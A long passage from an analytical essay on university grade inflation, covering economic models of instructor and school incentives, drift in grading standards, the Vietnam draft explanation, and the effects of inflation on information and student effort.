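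*Instructor Value-Added in Post-Secondary Education* (Warnick, Light and Yim, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of leniency with good teaching. It uses evaluations from Texas Tech University for 2006 to 2023 and estimates each instructor's value-added, meaning how much the instructor improved students' grades in the following semester. It measures leniency as the gap between the average grades an instructor gave and those given by colleagues teaching the same subject at the same level. An instructor whose evaluations were one standard deviation better was about 0.16 standard deviations more lenient, but only 0.08 to 0.10 standard deviations higher in value-added. Evaluations had no detectable relationship with how much an instructor raised students' later earnings.

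In the 2025 version of the paper, evaluations track leniency about twice as closely as value-added. Morrill cites a 2026 version in which the ratio is about three. But the 2025 measure of leniency does not control for students' backgrounds, so an instructor with an unusually able class would count as lenient. An instructor who taught the course unusually well would also count as lenient.

In the internal Harvard analysis in Claybaugh's report, grades predicted evaluation scores only weakly and workload did not predict them at all. This is compatible with the Texas Tech results, where a correlation of 0.16 or 0.17 means that leniency accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in evaluations. Evaluations can be more closely related to leniency than to good teaching and still be only weakly related to both.

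The typical instructor might gain little from leniency. Among instructors at Texas Tech without long-term contracts, those with evaluations one standard deviation better were 4 percentage points more likely to be teaching there the following year. If leniency causes better evaluations, an instructor who became one standard deviation more lenient would improve their evaluations by about 0.16 standard deviations. By a rough calculation, that would raise their chance of keeping the job by about 0.6 percentage points.

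Instructors with low evaluations have more at stake. Those in the bottom 5 percent were nearly 30 percent less likely to stay than those in the top 5 percent, and much less likely to stay than those just above the bottom group. An instructor near the bottom might reasonably give a few extra A's, even if the expected improvement in evaluations is small. Value-added did not significantly predict who stayed.

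### Why a false belief would be enough

Harvard's faculty believe that their grades determine their evaluations, whatever the internal analysis says. In Morrill's model this is all that leniency requires, because an instructor decides how to grade before the evaluations come in. One can write the gain from evaluations as

α = w × s,

where w is how much the instructor cares about evaluations and s is how much the instructor expects them to improve with more A's. The true value of s affects the scores that arrive at the end of term, but the instructor's estimate of s determines the grades. Suppose an instructor with μ = 0.6 faces no pressure except evaluations, finds grading costless and expects α = 0.1. This instructor gives A's to 67 percent of the class even if 50 percent would have earned exactly the same evaluations.

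The belief that lenient grading earns better evaluations could survive for a long time. A lenient instructor who receives good evaluations takes them as confirmation and never learns how students would have responded to stricter grading, while a strict instructor with poor evaluations can blame the grades. Instructors could test the belief by grading a course more strictly for a year or two, but those who worry most about evaluations are the least likely to try it.

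The faculty may also be partly right. The median grade at Harvard is now an A, so grades differ less between courses than they could, and small differences may not affect evaluations much. The analysis provides little evidence about what would happen to an instructor who returned to the grades of 2005 while colleagues kept theirs. That instructor's grades would be far outside the range students now experience, and their evaluations might suffer badly.

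### Competition for enrolment

Students choose courses partly based on grading, so instructors can attract more students by giving higher grades. Ahn, Arcidiacono, Hopson and Thomas (2024), in *Equilibrium grading policies with implications for female interest in STEM courses*, estimated a model of this competition for students with data from the University of Kentucky. In the model, as Morrill describes it, each professor has an ideal enrolment and an ideal average grade. Professors whose courses are in low demand raise grades to attract students, and those with too many students lower grades to deter some of them.

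Enrolment can therefore push grades up or down, as in Morrill's model, where γ can be positive or negative. This would help explain why grades can stay low in a crowded introductory science course while they rise in an under-enrolled elective. Ahn and colleagues also found that tenured and tenure-track faculty preferred lower grades than lecturers. That fits the idea that less secure instructors are more lenient, though the two groups may differ in other ways. Ahn and colleagues inferred these preferences from patterns of grades and enrolment, and they assumed from the start that professors care about class size.

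Competition can raise grades even when no course ends up with more students. Suppose two electives share 100 students, and one student switches to the course with the higher share of A's for each percentage point of difference. Both start with 50 students and give 50 percent A's. The first raises its share to 60 percent and attracts ten students from the second. The second then does the same, so both have 50 students again but give more A's. Neither can return to 50 percent A's without losing ten students to the other. One Harvard professor described grading there as "a race to the bottom" for this reason.

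### Why schools inflate

A dean or university president could in principle restrain instructors who compete like this, but schools have their own incentives to inflate grades. *A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation* (Chan, Li and Suen, 2005) shows how a school can benefit from inflated grades even when employers know exactly what it is doing.

In their model, a school has good students and mediocre ones. Some years it has a strong class with many good students, and other years a weak class with fewer. The school knows which it has, but employers see only how many A's it gives. They pay each graduate what they expect the graduate to be worth. When they see a lot of A's, they can't tell whether the class is strong or the grading is easy. The school wants all its graduates to earn well but cares more about the good ones, perhaps because they are likely to donate the most.

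Suppose a school graduates 100 students a year. Three years in ten are strong, with 60 good graduates, and the rest are weak, with 40. A good graduate is worth $90,000 a year to an employer and a mediocre one $60,000. The school counts a dollar earned by a good graduate three times as heavily as a dollar earned by a mediocre one. In a weak year it can honestly give 40 A's or pretend the year is strong and give 60.

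If employers believed the school always graded honestly, they would pay every A student $90,000. In a weak year, the school could then give A's to 20 mediocre students and raise each one's salary by $30,000 without lowering the pay of good students. It would do this every weak year, and employers would soon stop trusting its grades.

If instead the school always gave 60 A's, employers would learn that most such years were weak and would pay A students only $83,000. In a weak year, the 20 mediocre students would still gain $23,000 each, but the 40 good students would lose $7,000 each, and the school gives their losses three times as much weight. The weighted losses would exceed the gains, so the school would rather grade honestly.

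The school ends up between these extremes. Chan and colleagues show that it inflates in a fraction p of weak years, where

p = [π/(1 − π)] × (φF/φU) × 1/(R − 1).

Here π is the chance of a strong year, φF and φU are the shares of good students in strong and weak years, and R is the extra weight on good students. With the numbers above,

p = (0.3/0.7) × (0.6/0.4) × (1/2) ≈ 0.32.

The school inflates grades in about a third of its weak years. When employers see 60 A's, they pay each A student about $85,700, and at that salary the school's gain from inflating equals its loss.

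Grade inflation helps mediocre students but hurts good students and the school. In weak years the school does no better on average than if it graded honestly, and in strong years employers discount grades that its students have earned. The school would be better off if it could commit to honest grading, but in any weak year it has a reason to break that promise, and employers know this.

The formula also implies that a school inflates more often when strong years are more common, because a generous set of grades is then more believable. If half of all years were strong, the school would inflate in 75 percent of weak years. Elite schools may inflate more for this reason, since their claim that their students are simply very good is more credible. Chan and colleagues also argue that when employers catch a mediocre student with an A, it embarrasses a physics department more than a sociology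 department, because competence in physics is easier to examine. They therefore expect physics to inflate less.

### How inflation spreads between schools

When two schools tend to have strong and weak classes in the same years, grade inflation at one makes inflation easier at the other. If one school grades honestly and gives few A's, employers suspect that the year was weak everywhere and distrust the other school if it gives many. If the honest school starts to inflate its grades, employers catch the other's inflation less often.

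The effect can be large. In an example with the same shares of good students and the same school priorities as before, strong and weak years are now equally common, and the two schools' classes match in 80 percent of years. Under Chan and colleagues' equations, a school whose neighbour is always honest does best by inflating in about 27 percent of its weak years. This rises to about 53 percent if the neighbour inflates in half of its own weak years, and to 75 percent if the school has no informative neighbour.

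Inflation spreads between schools in this model because each school that inflates weakens a check on the others. Even so, Chan and colleagues show that adding schools whose quality is related gives employers more grades to compare and so reduces inflation, though it may not eliminate it.

Popov and Bernhardt (2010), in *University Competition, Grading Standards and Grade Inflation*, doubt the central assumption. They ask why the quality of a large student body should vary so much from year to year without employers noticing, when schools' average admissions test scores are widely known. Chan and colleagues had already answered part of this objection, noting that admissions scores don't reveal what students learned at college and that the model can also describe a single department or class. These points make the assumption more plausible, though it is less clear that employers look at the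 distribution of grades in a single class.

Yang and Yip (2003), in *An Economic Theory of Grade Inflation*, object that occasional inflation in weak years does not match grades that are constantly higher than they were thirty years earlier. In their model, employers pay everyone in the same job the same salary, whichever school they attended, so the value of an A depends on the average quality of A students from all schools. A school that supplies 1 percent of those students bears only about 1 percent of the damage when it gives A's to weak ones, but keeps the whole benefit. Every school therefore inflates, and all end up worse off. The salary assumption is strong, and Popov and Bernhardt complain that in the resulting equilibrium employers learn nothing about students from grades.

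These models could apply to any evaluator who knows more than the audience and cares about whoever is being evaluated. Chan and colleagues mention auditors who want to keep their clients, and stock analysts who issue far more "buy" than "sell" recommendations.

### When strategic grading might help

Boleslavsky and Cotton, summarising their paper *Grading Standards and Education Quality* (2015), argue that grade inflation may bring a benefit, while most of the other economists treat it as a pure loss to schools and students. In their model, schools compete to place graduates through their grading policies and their investment in teaching. Employers judge a graduate by the transcript and the school's reputation. When schools inflate grades, transcripts become less informative and employers rely more on reputation, so schools have more to gain from improving their teaching. Students may also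 work harder if they expect better teaching to make their effort more productive.

If investment in teaching is fixed, grade inflation does only harm in this model too. Strict grading would make the best graduates easier to identify and encourage students to study. But Boleslavsky and Cotton show that if schools can adjust that investment, the gain in graduates' average ability may outweigh the loss of information. Employers may then be more likely to hire an able graduate when schools can inflate grades than when they can't.

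This result describes what could happen, and it depends on how schools acquire their reputations. If employers learn over time which schools teach well, a school that wants a better reputation has to teach better. If employers mostly notice how selective a school is, the school could instead spend money on attracting stronger applicants. The argument weakens the case for assuming that strict grading must be better for everyone, but it provides no evidence that colleges with rising grades have improved their teaching.

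### A level of leniency is not a trend

All of these models explain why grades might be too high, but they are much less successful at explaining why grades keep rising. In Tyner and Gershenson's terms, they describe static grade inflation, whereas the evidence from repeated exams concerns dynamic grade inflation.

In Morrill's model, an instructor with b = 0.1 and λ = 0.6 gives 67 percent A's every year. Competition between electives doesn't change this. The benefit of attracting one more student stays the same as grades rise, while the burden on the instructor's conscience grows as the share of A's moves further from one-half, so grades stop rising where the two balance. The model can produce a rise over decades only if b grows or λ shrinks over those decades, and if both can vary freely, it can fit almost any history of grades.

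Some of the incentives did change. In 2008 Harvard's faculty voted to make course evaluations compulsory, which instructors could previously opt out of, and Claybaugh believes that this intensified the competition. That would raise α once, which might explain a step upwards in grades over the next few years. But grades at Harvard were rising before the vote, and the rise sped up only in the late 2010s, about a decade later. Chan and colleagues also suggest that students and parents have come to expect more for their money and that universities have given evaluations more weight in promotions. These changes may well have mattered, but the model does not explain why they happened.

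Popov and Bernhardt offer a longer-lasting cause. In their model, universities lower the cut-off for an A when skilled jobs become more plentiful, because employers are then willing to hire less able A students. Standards would therefore keep falling through decades of growth in skilled work. This fits their own figures only loosely, because steady growth in skilled jobs doesn't explain why so much of the rise in grades came before 1980. At the leading universities with data for the whole period, the average GPA rose by 0.76 points between 1960 and 2000. The rise after 1980, measured on a slightly different set of leading universities, was only 0.24 points.

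A single change can also look like a trend if schools respond to one another slowly. Chan and colleagues point this out, and the two-school example shows how. Suppose both schools start out honest, and each year each adjusts its policy to what the other did the year before. After the first adjustment they inflate in 27 percent of weak years, then in 40, 48 and 52 percent, and they eventually settle near 56 percent. Someone who watched only the first few years might well expect the rise to continue.

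But each step is smaller than the last, and the average share of A's at these schools rises only from 50 to about 56 percent before it stops. At Harvard, the share rose by 36 percentage points in twenty years, and it rose faster in the second decade than in the first. Chan and colleagues concede that their model "says little about why they keep rising".

Grades could keep rising under constant incentives if the standard that restrains instructors shifted too. In Morrill's equation, conscience always pulls the instructor back towards the same share of A's. If instructors instead compared their grades with the previous year's norm, the same small pull towards leniency would raise grades every year.

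## How standards move when no single grade looks wrong

An instructor who checks this year's grades against last year's is unlikely to notice a slow change in grading, because classes also differ by chance. Suppose the instructor teaches 30 students a year and the standard deviation of individual grades, a measure of their spread, is 0.7 points. That is a realistic figure. Yang and Yip quote standard deviations for 1985–86 of 0.69 at Williams College and 0.77 across seven other US colleges. The standard error of the difference between two years' averages, which is the typical size of a purely accidental difference, is then

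0.7 × √(1/30 + 1/30) ≈ 0.18.

If the instructor becomes 0.06 points more lenient each year, about as fast as grades rose at the liberal arts college among students with the same score on the same exam, the yearly shift is only a third of the standard error. The class average would fall in about 37 percent of years despite the easier grading. A significance test at the usual 5 percent level would flag a change in about 6 percent of years, compared with 5 percent if the standard had not changed.

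After eleven years the shift is 0.66 points, more than three and a half standard errors, so anyone who compared the first class with the last would very probably find it. But the instructor would have to keep the old grades and think to look at them, and comparing each class with the one before gives no reason to do so.

A registrar can detect rising grades more easily. With 1,000 students a year, the standard error falls to about 0.03, so a shift of 0.06 is close to statistical significance after one year. This is why universities usually know that their grades are rising. But the registrar sees only the transcripts, and the instructors who read the essays each have too few students to notice the rise.

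### Graders who agree may all have moved

Universities often check grading by asking whether graders agree. To see why this misses drift, write the grade that a grader gives to a piece of work as

grade = q + s + r + e,

where q is the quality of the work, s is a shift that all graders share in that year, r is the grader's personal leniency and e is random error. When two graders mark the same essay in the same year, q and s are the same for both. The difference between their grades depends only on r and e. If s rises from 0 to 0.66 over eleven years, the two graders disagree exactly as much as before. The correlation between their grades doesn't change either, at least until they reach the top of the scale.

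Any measure that compares graders with their colleagues can miss a rise in grades that they all share. Rosovsky and Hartley describe an index that Harvard sent its professors every year, comparing the grades in each of their courses with the departmental average. Professors could see from it that they were unusually generous, but if their grades rose in step with the department's, the index would have stayed the same.

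Claybaugh recommends that teaching fellows, the graduate students who do much of the marking at Harvard, calibrate their marking on papers before they assign final grades. That should make sections of a course more consistent, which students want. But calibration would keep the standard the same from year to year only if the fellows used the same papers, with the same agreed marks, every time.

### How small pushes accumulate

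Whether small shifts add up depends on what graders compare their grades with. Let L be a grader's leniency this year, in grade points, and let L* be the leniency that corresponds to the original standard. Suppose next year's leniency is

L(next) = wL + (1 − w)L* + b.

Here w is the weight the grader puts on last year's practice, and b is a constant push towards higher grades, which could come from any of the incentives already described. If w is 0, the grader goes back to the original standard every year and departs from it only by b. If w is 1, the grader starts each year from where the previous year's standard ended.

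Leniency stops rising when next year's value equals this year's. Setting L(next) = L gives

L = L* + b/(1 − w).

With b = 0.02 and w = 0.9, grades settle 0.2 points above the original standard, ten times the yearly push. With w = 1, nothing pulls the grader back, so leniency grows by 0.02 points a year until grades reach the top of the scale.

| Weight on last year's practice (w) | Shift after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years | Final shift |
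|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | No limit |

The numbers in this illustration are invented, and real graders are unlikely to follow so simple a rule. But it shows that small differences in w near the top of its range can have large effects in the long run. After twenty years, graders with w = 0.99 would be almost impossible to tell apart from graders with w = 1, although grades would eventually level off only with w = 0.99.

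The equation also helps test Rosovsky and Hartley's claim that grade inflation sustains itself once it has started. They argue that when enough professors raise their grades, the rest must follow or put their own students at a disadvantage, and a new norm forms. Suppose an emergency makes everyone 0.4 points more lenient and the push then disappears, so that b = 0. If w is 0.9, only 0.14 points of that leniency remain after ten years. If w is 1, all of it remains, but grades do not rise any further. Conformity can therefore explain why grades stay high after the original cause has gone, but not why they keep rising, which requires a continuing push.

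The pandemic was an emergency of this kind. Harvard's grades stayed at the higher level afterwards, whereas English universities reversed some of their earlier generosity. Institutions seem able to change how much weight they give to last year's practice.

### Judging that feels easier

Grading standards may drift even without pressure from students or colleagues. In *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?*, O'Connor and Cheema propose that people give higher ratings as they get used to judging, because judging becomes faster and easier and they mistake this ease for quality in the work.

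The researchers first tested the idea on *Dancing with the Stars*, an American television contest that pairs celebrities with professional dancers. The same three judges served for 20 seasons, two a year, and gave 5,511 scores. Their average scores rose season by season, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make*. Since the judges did not change, the rise cannot be due to lenient judges replacing strict ones.

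The University of Virginia's *From Amazon to ‘Dancing with the Stars,’ Judges’ Ratings Rise Over Time* describes several checks on whether scores rose because the dancing improved. The rise remained when the researchers controlled for the experience and quality of the professional partners. They also looked separately at professionals who had danced in both the first ten seasons and the last ten, in case the show had begun to attract better ones. The most useful check involved guest judges, whose scores did not rise over the seasons, as they should have if the dancing had improved. If there were few guests, though, this comparison would be weak because it could miss a modest rise. O'Connor also mentioned that the show's audience had shrunk, which is poor evidence about the dancing.

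The second study used grades from 991 course sections at a large US university between 2000 and 2009. When the same instructor taught a course repeatedly, later sections received higher grades. Over about 20 successive offerings, the average went from a B-plus to an A-minus. That is about 0.02 points per offering, which no instructor would notice in a class of 30. (The University of Virginia's account gives 1,854 courses over the ten years, and may be counting some that the main analysis left out.)

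O'Connor and Cheema controlled for the calendar year, so a general rise in grades across the university does not explain the result. They also report that neither better teaching nor better student performance explains it. Better teaching is still the hardest alternative to rule out, because instructors tend to improve with practice.

In an experiment that avoided this problem, 168 students read and rated ten short stories over two weeks, one a day, in random order. The later stories were no better on average than the earlier ones, but participants tended to rate each story higher than the last. They had nothing to gain from generous ratings, since no author would evaluate them in return. Ratings can therefore rise even when the work is not improving and the raters do not face the incentives that instructors do.

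The participants said rating had become easier, quicker and more enjoyable, but they did not think their ratings had become more favourable. If professors are equally unaware of their own drift, a professor's assurance that they grade as they always have is weak evidence that they do.

Whether ease is the reason is less certain. In a further online study, participants who found the ratings easier to make also gave higher ones, and the researchers concluded that ease explained the rise. But this is a correlation, and something else that changes with practice could cause both. In *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, Unkelbach and Memmert (2014) propose instead that order effects arise because judges have to work out during a series how to translate what they see into points on a scale. Someone who has read only two stories might hold back the top marks in case a better one turns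 up. This could explain a rise over ten stories, but it fits the dance judges less well, because they should have learned the scale long before the twentieth season.

The researchers also found that the scores given by 865 top Amazon reviewers rose, even after controlling for product quality. But reviewers choose what they buy, and may get better at choosing things they like.

Even if the effect is real, it can raise a university's grades for decades only if new instructors also adopt the current level of leniency. Suppose each instructor teaches one course a year for twenty years, becomes 0.02 points more lenient each time and then retires. If all new instructors start at the original standard, the department always has the same mix of strict beginners and lenient veterans, and its average stays about 0.2 points above that standard. If they instead start at the department's current average,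 the average rises by about 0.02 points a year for as long as the pattern lasts.

### What graders come to regard as normal

One way the current level could be passed on is through anchoring, which means setting a judgement close to a value already seen. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* found evidence of anchoring among essay raters, whose marks moved towards the marks they had just given. The effect was stronger in some raters than in others, and their experience, severity and consistency with other raters together explained about half of this variation. Last year's grade sheet could plausibly influence an instructor in a similar way, but the study concerned essays marked one after another, and a year is a much longer gap.

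A norm shift is a change in what a group of graders considers a normal grade. It could happen even if nobody looks at last year's numbers, because instructors learn from colleagues and students what a B is supposed to mean. *Where All Grades Are Above Average* (Rojstaczer, 2003) describes this from the author's experience as an instructor at Duke University. Rojstaczer had stopped giving C's more than two years earlier, after realising that this way of grading "had become anachronistic". A good class now received grades from A to B-minus, and a class that wasn't very good received A-minus to B-minus.

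*Perspectives and Experiences of Clinical Neurology Faculty Regarding the End-of-Rotation Assessment* reports interviews with doctors who assess medical students. One doctor said that students do meet expectations but that a mere pass has become "almost bad". The meaning of the wording on the form had changed, even though nobody had rewritten it.

Rojstaczer and the neurologist knew that the norm had moved and went along with it, but other graders may not know it has moved. Minding the Campus' *Grade Inflation* (2014) quotes two Canadian researchers who reported in 2007 that many people at Canadian universities, including professors who had never known the older system, thought inflated grades were normal. Students' expectations can shift too. Rosovsky and Hartley cite a 1999 study of five courses at one university, in which even students who described their own work as average expected A's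 or B's.

Claybaugh describes several such pressures at Harvard, including the fear of being an outlier. Faculty know that others will call their grading tough or easy compared with their colleagues'. If the department's average is 3.3, an instructor who averages 3.0 is 0.3 points below it. If the department's average rises to 3.6, the same instructor is 0.6 points below it without having changed anything.

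Students who arrive with nearly perfect high school grades add to this because they want to protect a 4.0. One said in the survey, "We are terrified of the A-". So many transcripts are almost all A's that a lower grade stands out more and hurts the student more, which makes it harder for an instructor to give one.

The college's appeals to support struggling students changed what instructors thought grades were for. One faculty member described a shift from critical feedback to emotional support. Claybaugh reports that many instructors would like to shift back but fear complaints and wonder whether the administration would defend them.

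Finally, some instructors now give an A to every student who completes the assigned work, under names such as "ungrading" and "contract-based learning". Claybaugh accepts that there are educational arguments for this, and an instructor can defend it as a deliberate choice. Nobody who looked at one such course would find an error in its grades. But an A is still supposed to measure the quality of the work, and a completion grade does not. Students seem to have absorbed the newer meaning. Nearly all those surveyed judged the fairness of grades by effort, and only one talked about mastering skills or material.

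Some of this is on record, including the entrants' median high school GPA and the rising share of A's. The evidence for a link between them is the testimony of the faculty surveyed. Nobody has measured how much of the rise at Harvard came from fear of being an outlier or from the college's appeals. Completion-based grading would be the easiest to measure, since syllabuses show which courses use it and when they adopted it.

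### The Vietnam draft

The best-known story of a norm shift concerns the late 1960s. During most of the Vietnam War, American men could defer conscription while at college. According to the story, professors raised grades so that their students could keep their deferments, and this favour to young men eventually became the norm for everyone. Rosovsky and Hartley, who give a full version, quote a professor at the University of Florida who recalled that he and his colleagues had escaped the war as graduate students and knew this was unfair. He said he gave a B to a student who deserved a D, because a C would have sent the student to Vietnam.

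The timing fits. Rosovsky and Hartley cite surveys by Arvo Juola of Michigan State University, in which the average GPA rose by 0.43 points between 1960 and 1974. It rose fastest between 1968 and 1972 and then levelled off. Rojstaczer and Healy's *Grading in American Colleges and Universities* (2010) also reports a rapid rise in the 1960s, followed by about a decade of static or falling grades.

Some of the testimony dates from the period itself. The Harvard Crimson's *LBJ Wants Your GPA* quotes a 1966 memo by John R. Seeley, the chair of a sociology department, who asked whether professors were willing to hold "life-and-death probability powers" over their students. He suggested that they might stop grading or give everyone equally high grades. The memo shows that the idea was being discussed, but not how many professors acted on it.

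UNO Digital Humanities Projects' *1966* explains that the director of the draft announced in March 1966 that students could qualify for deferment through their class standing, their score on a special test, or both. Where class standing counted, a passing grade could still be too low for deferment. This weakens Minding the Campus's argument that the draft can explain only a tiny part of the rise in grades because most of the change was from C's to B's and from B's to A's, and a student with a C was already passing and in no danger of expulsion.

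But class standing also complicates the draft story, because raising everyone's grades by the same amount leaves their ranks unchanged. Each professor had a reason to be lenient, since he could lift his own students past classmates who took other courses. If all professors did the same, though, no student would be any safer from the draft.

A second objection is that women's grades rose as much as men's, although women were not subject to the draft. This proves little in mixed classes, because a professor who lowers the cut-off to protect the men lowers it for the women too. The rise at women's colleges is stronger evidence, because the draft could have affected grades there only indirectly, for example if those colleges were keeping up with others.

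The American draft explains even less about Canada, where it did not apply. Minding the Campus describes a very similar rise in grades at Canadian universities after several provinces decided in the 1970s to drop standardised tests. If that timing is right, grades rose after universities lost a fixed reference. Minding the Campus instead blames student protest, which it says made professors afraid to grade strictly. That explanation would cover women and Canadians, but it relies at least as heavily on impressions of how professors felt.

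Grades had also begun to rise before the war, and not only at Harvard. Rojstaczer and Healy found measurable increases in the 1930s and 1940s. The Harvard Crimson's *A Vicious Spiral* cites Harry Lewis's figures showing that 1970 to 1985 was the only fifteen-year period in eighty years when grades at Harvard did not go up. The physicist and blogger Chad Orzel pointed out that the share of A's roughly doubled between 1966 and 1974 but had been climbing since 1960. By his reading of the graph, the points for 1960 to 1966 lie on the same sloping line as those for 1988 to 2008.

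If Orzel is right about the line, grades rose well above an older trend during the war years and had returned to it by the late 1980s. The accumulation formula gives roughly this pattern when w is below 1 and a temporary push is added to a permanent one. The pattern is evidence against the idea that wartime leniency became a lasting norm. But Orzel drew the line by eye, and the ups and downs could have had quite different causes. He also suggests that the students who received those generous grades later became generous professors. This is possible, since grades began to rise again in the 1980s. Rojstaczer and Healy think compulsory student evaluations probably influenced the same rise.

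The draft affected who was at college as well as how professors graded them. Card and Lemieux (2000), in *Going to College to Avoid the Draft*, examined the education of men and women born between 1935 and 1959 to estimate how many men stayed in education to avoid military service. If these extra men were weaker students, their presence should have lowered average grades, so professors must have become more lenient than the averages suggest. If fear of the draft made men study harder, some of the higher grades were deserved.

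Students' choices can also raise average grades without any change in standards. The Journalist's Resource describes a study in which fewer students specialised in the hard sciences when low grades could expose them to the draft. Science departments grade more strictly than most, so this shift would raise the average. In 1970, after protests over the invasion of Cambodia, Harvard let students choose between a letter grade and a plain pass once they knew how they had done. A student with an A, a B and two C's could turn the C's into passes and raise their GPA from 2.75 to 3.5.

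The rise in grades and the men's enrolment have been measured, but the claim that professors inflated grades to save students from the war comes from recollections and a few documents. The historian Maurice Isserman, in Hamilton College's *Isserman Quoted on Vietnam War and Possible Grade Inflation*, accepted that some professors refused to fail their male students but called it "hyperbole" to say this was the cause of grade inflation. A column in Jewish World Review notes that the explanation rests mostly on anecdotes. The war probably made the rise of the late 1960s steeper, but it can't have started the rise, because grades were already going up.

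### How to tell the explanations apart

Incentives, experience, anchoring and norm shifts can each produce the same rise in average grades, but their effects would differ in situations that researchers could observe or set up.

| Explanation | Old essays, marked again with nothing at stake | An instructor gets tenure | An instructor arrives from a stricter college |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Marks return to the old standard | Grades fall | Grades rise once the pressures are clear |
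| Experience | Practised graders give higher marks than new ones | No sudden change | Grades rise with each course taught |
| Anchoring | Marks follow the grades the marker has recently seen | No sudden change | Grades rise if the instructor sees predecessors' grades |
| Norm shift | Marks reflect the current norm | No sudden change | Grades approach those of colleagues |

The old essays would do the most to separate incentives from the other explanations. An instructor who inflates grades only to please students still knows what the work is worth. Harvey Mansfield, a professor of government at Harvard, came close to running this test when he began giving each student two grades, one for the official transcript and one he thought the student had earned, according to Minding the Campus. If many professors did this for years, a widening gap between the two grades would point to incentives or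 knowing conformity. If the private grades also rose, the professors' own standards would have moved. Mansfield is only one professor, and an unusually outspoken one, so his grades cannot represent those of his colleagues.

An experimenter could separate anchoring from a norm shift by showing graders high or low marks and telling them that the marks were chosen at random. Random marks carry no information about what colleagues consider normal, so any influence on the grades would be anchoring. The experimenter could then truthfully tell another group what marks colleagues had given to similar work. If this had a larger effect than the random marks did, it would suggest that graders were following a norm.

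The guest judges on *Dancing with the Stars* provide a little evidence. If everyone connected with the show had come to regard higher scores as normal, the guests' scores should have risen too. They didn't, which favours experience over a shared norm as the explanation in that case. Universities may be different, because their new instructors stay and learn local habits. New Harvard faculty tell Claybaugh that they are surprised by how leniently courses there are graded. Their first few years of grades would show whether they adopt the local level immediately, move towards it gradually or keep grading more strictly.

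These tests can identify what keeps grades high now, which may differ from what first raised them. If w is close to 1, grades raised by an incentive stay high after the incentive is removed. A university could abolish student evaluations, see no fall in grades and wrongly conclude that evaluations had never raised them.

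## What inflated grades do to information, effort and learning

Some people accept that graders have become more lenient, as the repeated exams suggest, but doubt that it matters, because employers adjust to the new norms. Morrill makes this argument and adds that nobody knows the best distribution of grades, so there is no reason to treat Harvard's 2005 grades as the right ones. *What Are Grades Made Of* also holds that people will read today's grades by today's norms, since anyone who remembers a time of uniform standards has retired.

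This argument covers the people who read grades. Grades also affect which courses students choose and how much they study, and an employer's adjustment years later may do little to change either.

### What readers can and cannot discount

Readers can correct for a uniform rise in grades only below the top of the scale. If every grade goes up by half a point, a 3.7 would previously have been a 3.2, but a 4.0 could have been anything from 3.5 to 4.0, and knowing the current norms does not narrow the range. Harvey Mansfield made this argument to Harvard colleagues who told him to simply read a B-plus as a C (quoted in Lindsay, 2014). An AI judge's scores would lose information in the same way if most answers got full marks.

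Readers of a transcript can partly correct for grade inflation. In 2005, 24 percent of grades at Harvard were A's, so if grades rank work correctly, the average A was at about the 88th percentile. Now 60 percent of grades are A's, and the average A is at about the 70th. A reader who knows this will not overrate the average A. But if the quality of the work hasn't changed, only two in five of today's A's would have been A's in 2005, and the transcript doesn't show which. *Dynamic Estimation of the Incentive Schemes and Signalling Costs of Grade Inflation* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a GPA of 4.0 used to place a student in the top 5 percent and now places them in the top 10 percent.

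Averaging grades over many courses helps distinguish students, but not much at the very top. Harvard's cut-off for highest honours rose from 3.976 in 2022 to 3.989 in 2025, so a student can now get only one A-minus and still qualify, down from two. The honour can therefore depend on a single grade and on how strict the instructor was.

People who have served on Harvard's prize committees told Claybaugh's office that they struggle to choose between students with identical GPAs. Some committees rely on confidential letters to find out which A students stood out. Others go by their own sense of which transcripts contain the harder courses. Both adjustments rely on evidence that students cannot see, and Claybaugh worries that this lets in bias. Graduate and professional schools also report having trouble telling Harvard students apart.

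Students lose information too. Harvard faculty say their grades separate work that meets expectations from work that doesn't, and little else. Yet most students surveyed still believed that grades showed whether they had mastered the material.

How much harm all this does depends on how informative the fine distinctions between grades were. If the difference between a 3.8 and a 3.9 mostly reflected luck and the choice of instructor, compression has removed a good deal of noise along with the signal. Nobody seems to have measured the proportions of signal and noise at Harvard.

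### When a student can only lose

A course in which a student is equally likely to get an A or a B is as likely to raise a 3.5 average as to lower it, but it can only lower a 4.0. As more students reach a 4.0, more of them have a reason to avoid unfamiliar courses.

Claybaugh reports that Harvard students choose their major by interest and usefulness, but feel compelled to choose individual courses that seem to guarantee an A over ones they would find more valuable. These choices push their GPAs closer together, which makes students more afraid of an A-minus.

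*A Second Chance at Success*, by Jiang, Chen and colleagues, supports the idea that fear of a low grade narrows students' choices. It examines a public university that switched between two grading schemes within seven years. Students took more academic risks under the scheme that let them repeat a course and replace the old grade in their GPA. This policy is itself lenient, so leniency does not always make students cautious; its effect depends on whether they can undo a bad result.

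Letter grades also affect students' course choices more directly. Owen compared students in introductory economics who had performed equally well but received different letters because the cut-offs moved. One higher letter grade, such as an A-minus instead of a B-plus, made a student about 2.6 percentage points more likely to take the next course. If some departments grade more generously than others, they will attract a few students better suited to another subject.

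Students who can't stand out through grades look for other ways to do so. At Harvard, some add a second major, a language citation or a concurrent master's degree, and others focus on pre-professional clubs. Claybaugh says students seldom do more for a course once they have secured the A. Several students recalled taking final exams they could have aced on the first day of class.

### Less study for the same grade

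In theory, an easier standard could make students work more or less. Denning and colleagues draw on models by the economists Costrell and Betts, in which a student works hardest when a grade is within reach but not assured. Lowering the cut-off encourages students who had given up on the grade to work harder and lets those who were going to get it anyway work less. The net effect depends on how many students are in each group.

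Babcock (2010), in *Real Costs of Nominal Grade Inflation*, analyzed course evaluations from twelve academic quarters at the University of California, San Diego, in which students reported their study time and expected grade. For the same course and instructor, students studied about half as much when the class expected an A on average as when it expected a C.

Reverse causation would hide the pattern Babcock found, because students who study more should expect higher grades. The true effect may therefore be larger. Babcock also found that a student's own expected grade mattered less than the average expectation of the rest of the class, which suggests that students respond to how demanding the course is, and not only to the grade they expect.

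The gap between an A and a C is two grade points, far more than grades have risen. If study time falls linearly as grades rise, the 0.76-point rise at leading universities between 1960 and 2000 would imply about 19 percent less study. Study time across American colleges fell by almost half over roughly that period, so easier grades could account for only part of the decline, even if the relationship is entirely causal.

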